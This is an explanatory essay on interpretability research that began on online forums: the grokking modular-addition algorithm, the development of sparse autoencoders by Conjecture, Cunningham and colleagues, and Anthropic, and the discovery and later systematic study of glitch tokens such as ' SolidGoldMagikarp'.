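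The ICLR programme lists *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Nanda and colleagues, as an oral presentation and a top 25% paper. OpenReview, where ICLR publishes its reviews, files it under "Social Aspects of Machine Learning", a category that includes AI safety and interpretability. The authors had to certify that the submission contained no link that could reveal who they were, but a reviewer who searched for its main finding could still have come across the post, with Nanda's name at the top.

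In a later review of his own post, Nanda wrote that submitting to ICLR had made the writing, ideas and experiments "much better and clearer", and he gave most of the credit to Chan. The drawback, he thought, was that some of the more interesting speculation ended up in an appendix. He found academic publishing conventions tedious and was unsure whether the effort was worthwhile. He thought peer review had made the work look more legitimate and easier to cite, but that ICLR accounted for less than half of the work's benefit in drawing people into the field, and that its popularity on Twitter mattered much more. This is one author's impression, and co-authors were improving the paper at the same time, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement was due to the reviewers.

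### Confirmation, qualification and separate discovery

Later research has mostly upheld the algorithm but complicated the explanation of grokking. Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2023) gave a fuller answer to the question about weight decay from the comments. They argued that the memorising and general circuits compete, and that the general one prevails because it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Memorising requires larger weights as the training set grows, while the general algorithm requires weights of about the same size however many examples there are. This implies that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if training continues on a small enough set of examples. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, Varma and colleagues confirmed this prediction, which they called ungrokking.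 They also confirmed a prediction of "semi-grokking", in which the delayed improvement is only partial. Nanda had thanked Varma for comments on the post, so this extension came from someone close to the original work.

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill and colleagues, ICLR 2023 workshop) described a similar competition in a network learning whether a few selected digits of a binary string contain an odd or even number of ones. A small group of neurons grew rapidly and took over from a larger group that generalised badly. This supports the idea that grokking involves one circuit replacing another, in a task that does not involve sines and cosines.

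The role of the weights is more contested. *Omnigrok*, by Ziming Liu and colleagues at MIT, also appeared at ICLR 2023. It attributed grokking to the overall size of the weights and found that changing their initial size could cause or prevent the delay. The effect also occurred outside arithmetic, though less dramatically. Golechha, in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, presented at an ICML 2024 workshop, disputed that weight size is the main cause, because networks also grokked when their weights were outside the range the theory expects. Nanda's measurements are compatible with both positions, because they show that weight decay drives the change in his networks but not that it must do so in others.

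In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that modest changes to a network's design could lead it to learn a different algorithm for modular addition. Nanda's algorithm, which they called the Clock, multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs. The Pizza averages the two points on the circle and uses the direction of the average to find the answer. The average of two opposite points lies at the centre and has no direction, so the method works badly for such pairs at a given frequency, and the network needs other frequencies to compensate. Nanda's account of his own networks still holds, but a researcher can't assume that every network that groks modular addition has learned the same algorithm.

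Other operations change the details too. *Interpreting Grokked Transformers in Complex Modular Arithmetic* (2024) studied networks trained on subtraction, multiplication and polynomials modulo 97. Training on subtraction made the network strongly asymmetric, presumably because the order of the inputs matters. Networks trained on multiplication used components at all frequencies instead of a few. Nanda and Chan helped Bilal Chughtai extend the analysis to a wider class of mathematical operations in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023).

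Others had also reached some of the findings separately. In a July 2022 preprint, a month before the post, Boaz Barak and colleagues showed that a network learning the odd-or-even task makes steady hidden progress before its performance suddenly improves. They introduced the term "progress measure", and the ICLR paper says its results echo theirs. Nanda mentioned in a footnote that a friend had come up with the trigonometric algorithm independently while exploring grokking.

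Among academics, the physicist Andrey Gromov is the most likely to have made the discovery independently. In January 2023 he published formulas for the weights of a simple network without attention that solves modular addition using waves. He started from a mathematical construction, whereas Nanda took apart a trained transformer. But Gromov's preprint appeared five months after Nanda's post, so we can't tell from the dates alone whether he knew of it. *Interpreting Grokked Transformers in Complex Modular Arithmetic* credits Nanda, Zhong and Gromov together. Gromov's network also helped to correct a suspicion, recounted in *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), that grokking might occur only in transformers. Nanda's post had already reported that a network without attention could grok modular addition and learned the same algorithm.

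By 2026 researchers were building on the result. In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, a contribution to ICML, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani treat it as established that transformers and recurrent networks (an older design that reads its input one item at a time) learn Fourier multiplication. They add a penalty that pushes the embedding towards a few frequencies from the start of training. The networks then avoid the long delay and train up to three times faster.

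In his review of the post, Nanda wrote that people overrate it because his methods are specific to modular addition and of little use on real language models. He added that grokking is fragile and occurs only when the amount of data and the training settings are just right. The network generalises at once if it has slightly more data and only memorises if it has slightly less.

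## Sparse autoencoders: a forum report and parallel work at Anthropic

In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, a London AI safety company, posted *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. It described a low-compute method for finding the separate concepts inside a language model. The method worked well on artificial data and poorly on a real model. By October 2023 two groups had made it work on real models, one supervised by Sharkey and the other at Anthropic, where researchers were already working on the same idea when they read the report.

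### More features than neurons

Many neurons in a neural network respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A researcher who sees that such a neuron is active learns little about the text.

In September 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied a possible explanation, which they called superposition, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Suppose a layer represents each concept, or feature, as a direction. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. It can hold many more if they are only nearly at right angles, but then reading one feature picks up some interference from the others. The interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning only a few are active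 at once. In the paper's small test networks, superposition arose during training when the features were sparse.

The paper suggested that researchers train models that don't use superposition, use a technique called dictionary learning to extract the features after training, or combine the two. Dictionary learning assumes that each vector in a large set is a sum of a few unknown directions, and tries to work out those directions.

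A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that does this in two steps. For an activation vector *x*, it computes

*c = ReLU(W·x + b)*

*x̂ = D·c*

The encoder (*W* and *b*) turns the activation into a list of coefficients, *c*. Each coefficient says how strongly one feature is present, and ReLU makes it zero or positive. The decoder, *D*, is the dictionary. Each of its columns is a direction of length 1, and the output *x̂* adds up these directions in the amounts given by *c*. The dictionary is overcomplete if it has more directions than *x* has numbers. Training adjusts *W*, *b* and *D* to minimise

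*loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α·(sum of the coefficients)*

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which pushes the network to use few features at a time. The researcher chooses the penalty's strength, *α*. The directions have a fixed length because the network could otherwise avoid the penalty by pairing tiny coefficients with very long directions.

Take a layer with only two neurons and three features, whose directions point 120° apart:

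*f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)*

If the second feature is active with strength 2, the activation is *x = (−1, 1.73)*. Both neurons are active, so neither one alone identifies the feature. Because the three directions add up to zero, *x* can be built from them in infinitely many ways, including with coefficients (0, 2, 0) or (1, 3, 1). The L1 penalty favors the first set, which adds up to 2, over the second, which adds up to 5.

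The penalty also favours the right dictionary. Four directions along the axes could reconstruct *x* perfectly, using 1 unit leftwards and 1.73 upwards, but the total would be 2.73 rather than 2. Over many examples, training should therefore prefer the directions that generated the data. An encoder whose rows are *f₁*, *f₂* and *f₃* gives −1, 2 and −1 for this activation, which ReLU turns into the correct (0, 2, 0). The method depends on sparsity because the features interfere when two are active together. For *f₁ + f₂*, the encoder gives 0.5 for each instead of 1.

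The penalty also makes the coefficients of active features too small. With *α* = 1, the best coefficient for the single active feature is 1.5, because raising it to 2 would add more to the penalty than it would take off the error. Sharkey later listed this systematic undershooting among the method's faults.

### The interim report

Nobody has a list of a real language model's features, so the team at Conjecture made artificial data with features they knew. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space as the features and made each data point by mixing an average of five of them at random strengths. Some features were more common than others. They trained autoencoders on this data and compared the learned directions with the true ones.

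Their measure was the mean max cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

*recovery = average over the true features of (highest cosine similarity with any learned direction)*

In the two-neuron example, the wrong dictionary of four axis directions would score 0.91, because in two dimensions every direction is close to some axis. The measure is much stricter in 256 dimensions, where the best match among 512 random directions would score only about 0.2.

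Recovery was almost complete when the dictionary was the right size and *α* was between about 0.03 and 0.3. It remained high for dictionaries up to eight times too large. This surprised the authors, who had thought an autoencoder might reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions. They mentioned a published proof that minimising the L1 penalty can recover the true features, but wrote that they were posting mainly to spread the news that "no fancy sparse coding methods are needed", at least for toy data.

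They then turned to the neuron activations of a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. Because the model's true features were unknown, they relied on signs that had worked on the toy data. For example, a dictionary that is too large should contain dead entries, which never activate, and two sufficiently large dictionaries should have mostly the same entries. But no dead entries appeared even in a dictionary of 102,400, and the similarity between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4.

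The result could mean that a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream contained more than 100,000 features, or that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough. The report told readers to be very skeptical of the result. It warned that, if the figure was right, extracting a large model's features might cost more than training the model. Sharkey later regretted giving a number because many people read too much into it.

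The comments were unusually technical. One reader thought it odd that larger dictionaries needed a larger *α*, and suggested a bug or a "weird design choice" that divided the penalty by the size of the dictionary. The reader was right about the division. Doubling the dictionary halved the penalty, so *α* had to double. The reply defended the choice as practical and corrected the text, which had left the division out. In his retrospective, Sharkey called the division "pretty silly" and said it had made good settings harder to find. He credited Logan Smith, from memory, with identifying the problem during the follow-up project. Although the reader had already pointed to the fault, the method did not change until someone tried to build on it.

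Other readers said that the toy data was too easy, with only two features per dimension, and that its "correlated" features were not really correlated. Another asked whether the method would find features in data that had none, such as random points in a square. The authors said they would be curious to see the result.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge did more experiments in January and February 2023 and posted the slides on 30 April. In *Minor sparse coding update*, they used toy data with eight features per dimension and a far smaller language model, with a 16-dimensional residual stream. The toy and real results now looked much more alike, so the researchers concluded that severe undertraining had probably caused the earlier mismatch. They estimated that one layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, and that people could easily label about 600 of them. One fired on the full stop after "Mr",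 "Mrs" or "Dr". But they had extrapolated the 600 from a sample, and they marked six of the 31 sample entries they showed as polysemantic or possibly so. One of those six responded to both equations and words about the brain.

### Cunningham and colleagues test the method on Pythia

Conjecture's code was proprietary, so others could not simply rerun the experiments. In June 2023, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the toy results with new, public code and help from Sharkey. The replicators planned to score the features automatically and move to larger models.

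Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues did both in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a preprint of September 2023. Hoagy Cunningham was affiliated with EleutherAI and MATS, Aidan Ewart with EleutherAI and the Bristol AI Safety Centre, and Logan Riggs Smith with EleutherAI. Sharkey had moved to Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Robert Huben listed no institution. He had a grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much AI safety research, and Riggs Smith had support from the Long-Term Future Fund, which also funds alignment work. Cunningham and colleagues write that their work builds on the forum report, which they cite by its web address.

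The team trained autoencoders on the residual streams of two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To compare thousands of features without examining each one by hand, they used a scoring method from OpenAI. GPT-4 writes a description of a feature based on passages where it is active. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's actual activations.

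The comparison included individual entries of the activation vector, random directions, and two standard statistical techniques. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are least like a bell curve. The autoencoder's features scored well above all of these in the early layers. By layer 4 ICA had caught up, and in the last layer the autoencoder's features scored barely better than the alternatives. Absolute scores were modest. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The negative score means that GPT-4's description of the second feature predicted its activity worse than chance.

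They also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should continue with "Bob". The team ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", then copied the coefficients of selected features into the run with "Bob". They could move the prediction to match the "Vanessa" run with fewer and smaller edits to features than to PCA components. This is better evidence than the automatic scores because it doesn't depend on GPT-4's descriptions, but it covers only one simple task.

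The dictionaries also lost information. When the team replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. In dictionaries trained on the neurons' outputs, where the Conjecture report had started, many entries died, sometimes leaving too few for the dictionary to be overcomplete. But training at this scale took less compute than feared, with each run finishing in under an hour on one GPU.

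ICLR accepted the paper for its 2024 conference. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) is the same paper with the authors in a different order, so reference lists give it under two different first authors. The paper combined the conversion and extension routes, because one author of the post brought the idea to the paper and four newcomers did most of the work of showing that it applied to real models.

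### Anthropic's version

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, the simplest language model they felt they didn't understand, and trained it on 100 billion tokens. They then trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, compared with the roughly 15 million that Conjecture had stored. They found that more data made features sharper. During training, they revived dead entries by resetting them to match inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly, which addressed the problem that had limited Cunningham and colleagues' work on neuron activations.

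Bricken and colleagues studied 4,096 features closely. Some were active on Arabic script, DNA sequences or base64, a way of writing binary data as text. For each of these features, the researchers calculated how likely the text was to be of that kind and compared the result with the feature's activity. They also deleted features to see which predictions got worse, and scored a random set by hand with a fixed rubric. Like the forum report, the paper had no single reliable measure of whether an autoencoder was working.

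Sharkey, Braun and Millidge ended their forum report by saying that models without superposition looked increasingly attractive, given how much computation it takes to extract features. Anthropic had tried to train such models and given up. Even when only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, neurons still responded to unrelated things. In a simplified case with four equally common features and a single on-off neuron, the model's loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for just one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training therefore favors neurons that respond to more than one feature.

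Anthropic published the work in its own online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, and invited outside researchers to comment. One of them, Neel Nanda, repeated the analysis on another one-layer model and found that many features were interpretable. But more than half of his autoencoder's features hardly ever fired, and their encoder directions were almost all the same. He couldn't explain the shared direction. The forum-derived paper went through conference review, while Anthropic's better-known paper was checked through invited comments and replications, which is closer to how a forum works.

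### Who had the idea first

Conjecture published its report first, nine months before the Cunningham preprint and almost ten months before Anthropic's paper. But the report was a response to Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*, which had already recommended dictionary learning as one of three approaches. Credit for choosing a sparse autoencoder to do the dictionary learning remains in dispute.

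An Anthropic researcher commented under the Conjecture report that the company had recently been doing very similar work, also with autoencoders. The Anthropic team had focused on improving the training method, and the commenter said it had not looked at several of the report's ways of choosing a dictionary's size. The reply from the report's author showed that they had not known about this work. Anthropic's private work was therefore under way when the report came out, but nothing public shows which group started first.

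The groups were in contact, however. Trenton Bricken, who later became first author on Anthropic's paper, commented on the Conjecture report. By June 2023 he had also reproduced its toy results at Anthropic, according to *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to the Anthropic paper, gave Cunningham and colleagues feedback on a draft, and the Anthropic paper's acknowledgments include Cunningham, Ewart, Smith and Huben.

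*Towards Monosemanticity* describes the interim reports as having "independently investigated" the approach, which is a fair description of how the work began. It also credits Sharkey and colleagues for focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was exploring them as one of several options, though it wrongly describes their language model as having one layer instead of six. Its statement of contributions says Bricken first implemented sparse autoencoders at Anthropic and argued for them, but gives no date. The report may have influenced the choice directly if he did so after reading Conjecture's draft, but if he did so before, it probably just encouraged a decision already made.

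Three days after Anthropic's paper came out, a co-author of the Cunningham preprint raised the same uncertainty in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*. The co-author wrote that both teams had followed the lead of the Conjecture report, but didn't know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. The two methods differed in ways that suggest the teams developed them separately. Cunningham's team worked on the residual stream and used one matrix for encoding and its transpose for decoding. Anthropic worked on neurons, trained separate encoding and decoding matrices, and subtracted a constant from the input.

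Sharkey thought the report had probably advanced this line of research by only 0.1 to 4 months. He also said that the two later projects partly vindicated publishing "quick, scrappy results", which was Conjecture's policy at the time. That view is reasonable, because the report reached people who could improve the method, and Anthropic might have published first if Conjecture had waited for good language model results.

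### Sparse coding before the forums

Both groups used existing mathematics. In the 1990s the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding, a form of dictionary learning, to explain how the visual cortex represents images. Computational linguists later applied it to word vectors, whose individual numbers are as hard to interpret as a language model's neurons.

Faruqui and colleagues, in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), converted ordinary word vectors into longer ones that were mostly zeros. They then looked at the words with the highest values on particular dimensions. One dimension of the original vectors grouped "due", "positive", "equal", "focus" and "respect", while one dimension of the new vectors grouped "fracture", "breathing", "wound", "tissue" and "relief". They judged the new groupings better but called that judgement subjective. The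 idea that an overcomplete, sparse dictionary makes representations easier to interpret was published seven years before the Conjecture report.

The autoencoder, or something close to it, had also been used before. In *SPINE* (2017), Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors, with a k-sparse design that limits how many units can be active at a time. *Word Equations* (2020) used an L1 penalty but built its dictionary from the vectors of real words, so each entry came with a label. This avoids having to work out afterwards what a feature means, but it rules out features that no single word expresses.

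Unlike word vectors, a language model's activations change with context. The nearest precedent for decomposing them is *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun and colleagues, 2021), which Olshausen coauthored. Yun and colleagues trained one dictionary on activations from all the layers of a transformer, required the coefficients to be positive and sparse, and interpreted each direction by looking at the text that activated it most. The later work did the same, except that each dictionary covered a single layer. More importantly, the later work trained an encoder to produce the coefficients in one pass, whereas the 2021 method solved for them iteratively. Bricken and colleagues also describe the 2021 dictionary as undercomplete, meaning it had fewer directions than dimensions. If so, it could not have separated features in superposition.

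The forum report added a connection between these pieces and superposition, a specific hypothesis about neural networks. It used an overcomplete dictionary because superposition predicts more features than dimensions, and it checked a very simple autoencoder against features known to be present. Anthropic later tried the older algorithms but preferred a simple autoencoder because it could handle billions of examples. The company's researchers also worried that a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the language model cannot use.

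The report's main text cites general work on sparse coding but not the papers on word vectors or the one by Yun. Cunningham and colleagues cite Yun, and Anthropic's paper covers most of this history. Rewriting the idea for a wider audience led researchers to link it to this earlier work. The forum's commenters gave useful criticism of the report but did not make that link.

### From central method to disputed tool

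Sharkey predicted in his retrospective that sparse autoencoders would be "a pretty central method" in interpretability for the foreseeable future, though he admitted he could not see very far ahead. For about a year this looked right. Google DeepMind's interpretability team built on the method and posted its results to the forum in April 2024. In *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a single anger feature steered a model better than an existing method did, but the obvious wedding features did notably worse. The team said it was unsure how useful this work would be for safety. Companies picked up the technique too. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, from Goodfire, a firm that sells interpretability tools, calls sparse autoencoders the most successful approach of their kind so far and lists the Conjecture report as its first reference.

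One popular redesign drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the *k* largest coefficients for each activation, so training no longer pushes the coefficients to be too small. The k-sparse idea dates from 2013, and *SPINE* had already used it on word vectors.

Doubts about what the features show became more serious in 2025, when *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which cites the forum report, applied the method to transformers that had never been trained. This was close to the test the commenter had proposed in 2022. Standard measures of autoencoder quality were broadly similar for random and trained models, across model sizes and layers. One likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about which words it received, and an autoencoder can find a readable pattern in that information. A random network has learned no concepts, so high scores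 alone don't show that an autoencoder has found concepts learned in training. The result weakens the evidence from the automatic scores in the Cunningham paper, which compared autoencoders only with other ways of choosing directions within a trained model. It affects the experiment with Bob and Vanessa less, because that experiment measured effects on the model's predictions.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on the Alignment Forum. The team had tried to detect harmful requests using autoencoder features, but a linear probe, which is a single direction fitted to labelled examples, was simpler and worked better on requests unlike those in its training data. The team said it would give sparse autoencoder research lower priority. AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, was published the same year and also ranked sparse autoencoders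 below simpler methods.

Kenny Peng and colleagues, a group of academics, responded to such findings by arguing that a probe can only look for a concept someone has already thought of and labelled, whereas an autoencoder can suggest concepts nobody was looking for. On this view, DeepMind tested autoencoders on a task where they have no special advantage. This is a good defence of using autoencoders to explore a model, but not of everything the method was originally meant to do. Cunningham and colleagues had hoped it would be a step towards a complete list of a model's features, which could be used to guarantee that the model would not do something dangerous, such as deceive people. A dictionary that loses information and misses harmful requests can't support such a guarantee.

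In a more recent forum thread about AI agents that search for better autoencoder algorithms, one researcher replied that people in the field already knew the older dictionary learning methods in 2024, and warned against assuming that the agents' improvements would carry over to real language models. Anthropic's J-lens doesn't require training a dictionary, but sparse autoencoders can also represent concepts that don't fit in a single token.

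## Glitch tokens: a forum discovery studied systematically by others

In February 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not repeat certain tokens from their own vocabulary, and that asking them to do so often produced bizarre output. They had found the tokens by accident during two months in SERI-MATS, an earlier name for the MATS training programme. Their post, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, is named after one of the tokens, which researchers now usually call glitch tokens. People with no apparent connection to Rumbelow and Watkins have since worked out how to detect glitch tokens automatically, how common they are and how to repair them.

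### An accidental find

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) were developing a way to find the prompt that makes a model most likely to produce a chosen output. The method depends on related tokens having similar embedding vectors. To check this, they sorted GPT-2's tokens into groups with k-means, an algorithm that gathers points around a set of averages, called centroids. They then looked up the token nearest to each centroid, expecting it to show what the group had in common. Instead the same few strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", often in groups they didn't belong to. (The space at the start of some tokens is part of the token.)

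Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the shortest vectors. Many were close to the centroid of the whole vocabulary. In GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was the fifth closest. But in the largest GPT-2, the strange tokens tended to be as far from the centroid as possible, and they had no good explanation for either pattern.

When they asked ChatGPT about " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered as if the word were "distribute". They then asked a GPT-3 model tuned to follow instructions to repeat strings, wording the request twelve ways. Its replies included statements that it could not hear, spellings of unrelated words, and insults. For " guiActiveUn" it answered "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. They had set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable token, so the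 answer should not have varied. They suspected that rounding errors were changing which token was chosen when the top probabilities were nearly equal. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI's models also varied at temperature zero on ordinary prompts, so the variation was not specific to the strange tokens.

They also ran all 50,257 tokens through GPT-3 and discarded those it repeated correctly. A second test, on ChatGPT, reduced the remaining few thousand to 374, or 0.7% of the vocabulary. They classed about 133 of these as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The confused tokens were mostly word fragments, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". By 14 February OpenAI had apparently patched ChatGPT, but the GPT-3 models still responded abnormally.

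### Why an untrained token breaks a model

The post's tentative explanation, which has held up, was that some tokens hardly ever occurred in training because OpenAI built the vocabulary from one body of text and trained the models on another, more carefully selected one.

GPT-2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes and merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. A string that is common in the sample gets its own token even if it is rare everywhere else. BPE also keeps the intermediate pieces. In GPT-2, " TheNitrome" is token 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is token 42,090, and the shorter one is almost never used once the longer one exists.

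A comment under the post explained that if one of these tokens never occurs in the training text, its row in the embedding matrix stays near its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if weight decay applies to it. A prompt containing the token therefore gives the later layers a vector they have never learned to process.

The unembedding matrix behaves differently because every row affects every prediction. If *h* is the final vector at some position, *p* the probability the model gives to a token, and *y* is 1 for the correct next token and 0 for all others, one step of plain gradient descent changes the token's row by

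*change in row = −(learning rate) · (p − y) · h*

For a token that is never the correct answer, *y* is always 0, so each step moves its row away from *h*. Over many steps, the rows for all such tokens end up pointing in a similar direction, away from the average final vector. The model therefore gives these tokens very low scores and can't output them.

The commenter thought that much of GPT-2's odd geometry came from its use of a single matrix for both embedding and unembedding. The commenter believed that GPT-3 had separate matrices and warned that the clustering results would not carry over to it. Other readers were less impressed, and one attributed the clusters to hubness, a known effect in which a few points in a high-dimensional space are close neighbours of very many others. Hubness could help explain why the same tokens kept appearing next to centroids, but it doesn't explain why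 a model can't repeat them.

### Tracing the strings

The vocabulary showed which strings had been common in OpenAI's sample but not where they came from. In the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, a reader reported finding a GitHub file that contained " SolidGoldMagikarp" and several of the other strings. Another reader explained that the file belonged to a leaderboard for r/counting, a Reddit community whose members post successive whole numbers. The strings were members' usernames. They could have become tokens that the model rarely encountered in training if posts without real text were filtered out of the model's training data but not the tokenizer's. ChatGPT had repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182", which suggests that the model was trained on a few examples, since these usernames mostly appeared next to numbers.

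Some of the people connected to the tokens joined the discussion. The creator of TPPStreamerBot, a Reddit bot that reposted a game streamer's messages, explained what it did. Greg Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer whose username is the token " gmaxwell", suggested that OpenAI had filtered out text defaming him, but other readers disputed this.

*SolidGoldMagikarp III*, posted on 14 February, collected the tokens' sources. Ten tokens came from Kerbal Space Program, a spaceflight game, and others from the back end of an online shop. A large group came from Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game. A reader later traced three more, fragments of the Japanese for "thirty-one", to a dungeon in the same game made for a promotion with the ice cream chain Baskin-Robbins.

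Most of these identifications rest on web searches, which show where a string exists but not whether OpenAI's sample contained that page. A later forum post, *Glitch Token Catalog*, counted tokens in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data in 20,610 files. "EStreamFrame" appeared in none of them, and "UCHIJ" appeared in five, always as part of "UCHIJAAAA" in Minecraft crash logs. But ".[", also on Rumbelow and Watkins's list, appeared in 20,604. The catalogue argued that whether a token glitches depends on how much it helps the model predict the surrounding text, since a model can learn to ignore even a frequent token. That may be right, but *SolidGoldMagikarp III* had already called the punctuation tokens borderline cases. A related post, *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, treated leftover BPE fragments as a separate category.

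### Fishing for Magikarp

Sander Land and Max Bartolo at Cohere, a company that builds language models, published the first systematic study across many models, *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). They replaced the search around centroids with a measure based on how training affects unused tokens, which they call under-trained.

For models with separate matrices, the measure is the length of the token's embedding row:

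*score(i) = ‖Eᵢ‖*

Under-trained tokens should have short rows because weight decay shrinks them or because they started out small. For models that share one matrix, the rows of unused tokens get pushed in a common direction, so Land and Bartolo first average the rows of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, to get a reference vector *u*. The score is one minus each row's cosine similarity with it:

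*score(i) = 1 − (Uᵢ · u) / (‖Uᵢ‖ ‖u‖)*

A low score on either measure makes a token suspicious. GPT-J has separate input and output embedding matrices and GPT-2 doesn't, which also explains the contradictory geometry in the forum post.

Land and Bartolo then test the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious scores. They write repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next, and confirm a candidate if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more. Before testing, they set aside tokens that can't be tested this way, including those the tokenizer never produces from ordinary text.

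The researchers checked the scores against the training data for OLMo, an open model whose developers could supply counts of how often each token occurred. The scores correlated with the counts across ten orders of magnitude. Running the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens confirmed 191 as glitch tokens, and running them on only the top 2% confirmed 175, or 92% of the total.

They tested 24 models and found under-trained tokens in all of them, typically 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. A selection, with the shares calculated from their counts:

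| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed / tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | its own | 67 / 999 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | its own | 10 / 993 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 / 993 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 70B | OpenAI's, extended | 462 / 2,540 | 0.36% |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | OpenAI's, extended | 2,047 / 2,968 | 1.35% |
| Gemma 2B | Google's | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.23% |
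| Gemma 7B | Google's | 800 / 5,117 | 0.31% |

GPT-NeoX and OLMo give the best evidence about the cause. They share a tokenizer, but GPT-NeoX's developers built it from the same dataset they trained the model on, while OLMo was trained on different data and has almost eighteen times as many faulty tokens. The tokenizer and data don't fully explain the number of faulty tokens, though, since the two Gemma models share a vocabulary but their counts differ by a factor of four. The method can't confirm more than 2% of a vocabulary as faulty, and in Qwen more than two-thirds of the candidates failed the test, so the true share is probably higher than the table shows.

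Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a glitch token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, whose vocabulary it came from, which qualifies the forum post. This doesn't show that GPT-2 handles the token well, because their threshold is strict and they acknowledge that a token can pass the test and still cause trouble. But Rumbelow and Watkins had shown the failure to repeat it mainly in ChatGPT and GPT-3.

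The paper could also trace tokens to their sources with better records than the forum had, because the developers of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, had published their tokenizer's data. Several long tokens came from one document that repeated a very long variable name to demonstrate how long names can be in the programming language Java, which shows that a single file can put a useless token into a vocabulary.

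Closed models don't expose their weights, so Land and Bartolo used a repetition test much like the one in the post. They found tokens that older OpenAI models and Claude 2.1 mishandled. Their method for open models needs a hand-picked reference set when the input and output embeddings share one matrix, and embedding length is less reliable if the developers didn't apply weight decay to the embeddings. They tested only models that use BPE.

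### Detection and repair

Software engineering researchers approached glitch tokens as a type of bug. An appendix to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes three of their tools. GlitchHunter (2024) repeatedly builds a graph of token embeddings and picks out clusters of candidates to test, an approach that resembles the clustering in the forum post. GlitchProber (2024) looks for unusual attention patterns and activations in the middle layers. GlitchMiner searches for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next, measured by entropy:

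*H = −(sum over all tokens of p · log p)*

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and highest when every token is equally likely. Rumbelow and Watkins had guessed that their tokens left the model maximally uncertain, but didn't measure its uncertainty.

Glitch tokens have been reported in newer models, although a later review of the forum post supposed that these models had mostly or entirely lost the problem. Willison noted that GPT-4 misread " davidjl", part of the username of r/counting's most prolific member. In *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, Willison (2025) linked to new cases that someone had found by asking those two models to repeat each string. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

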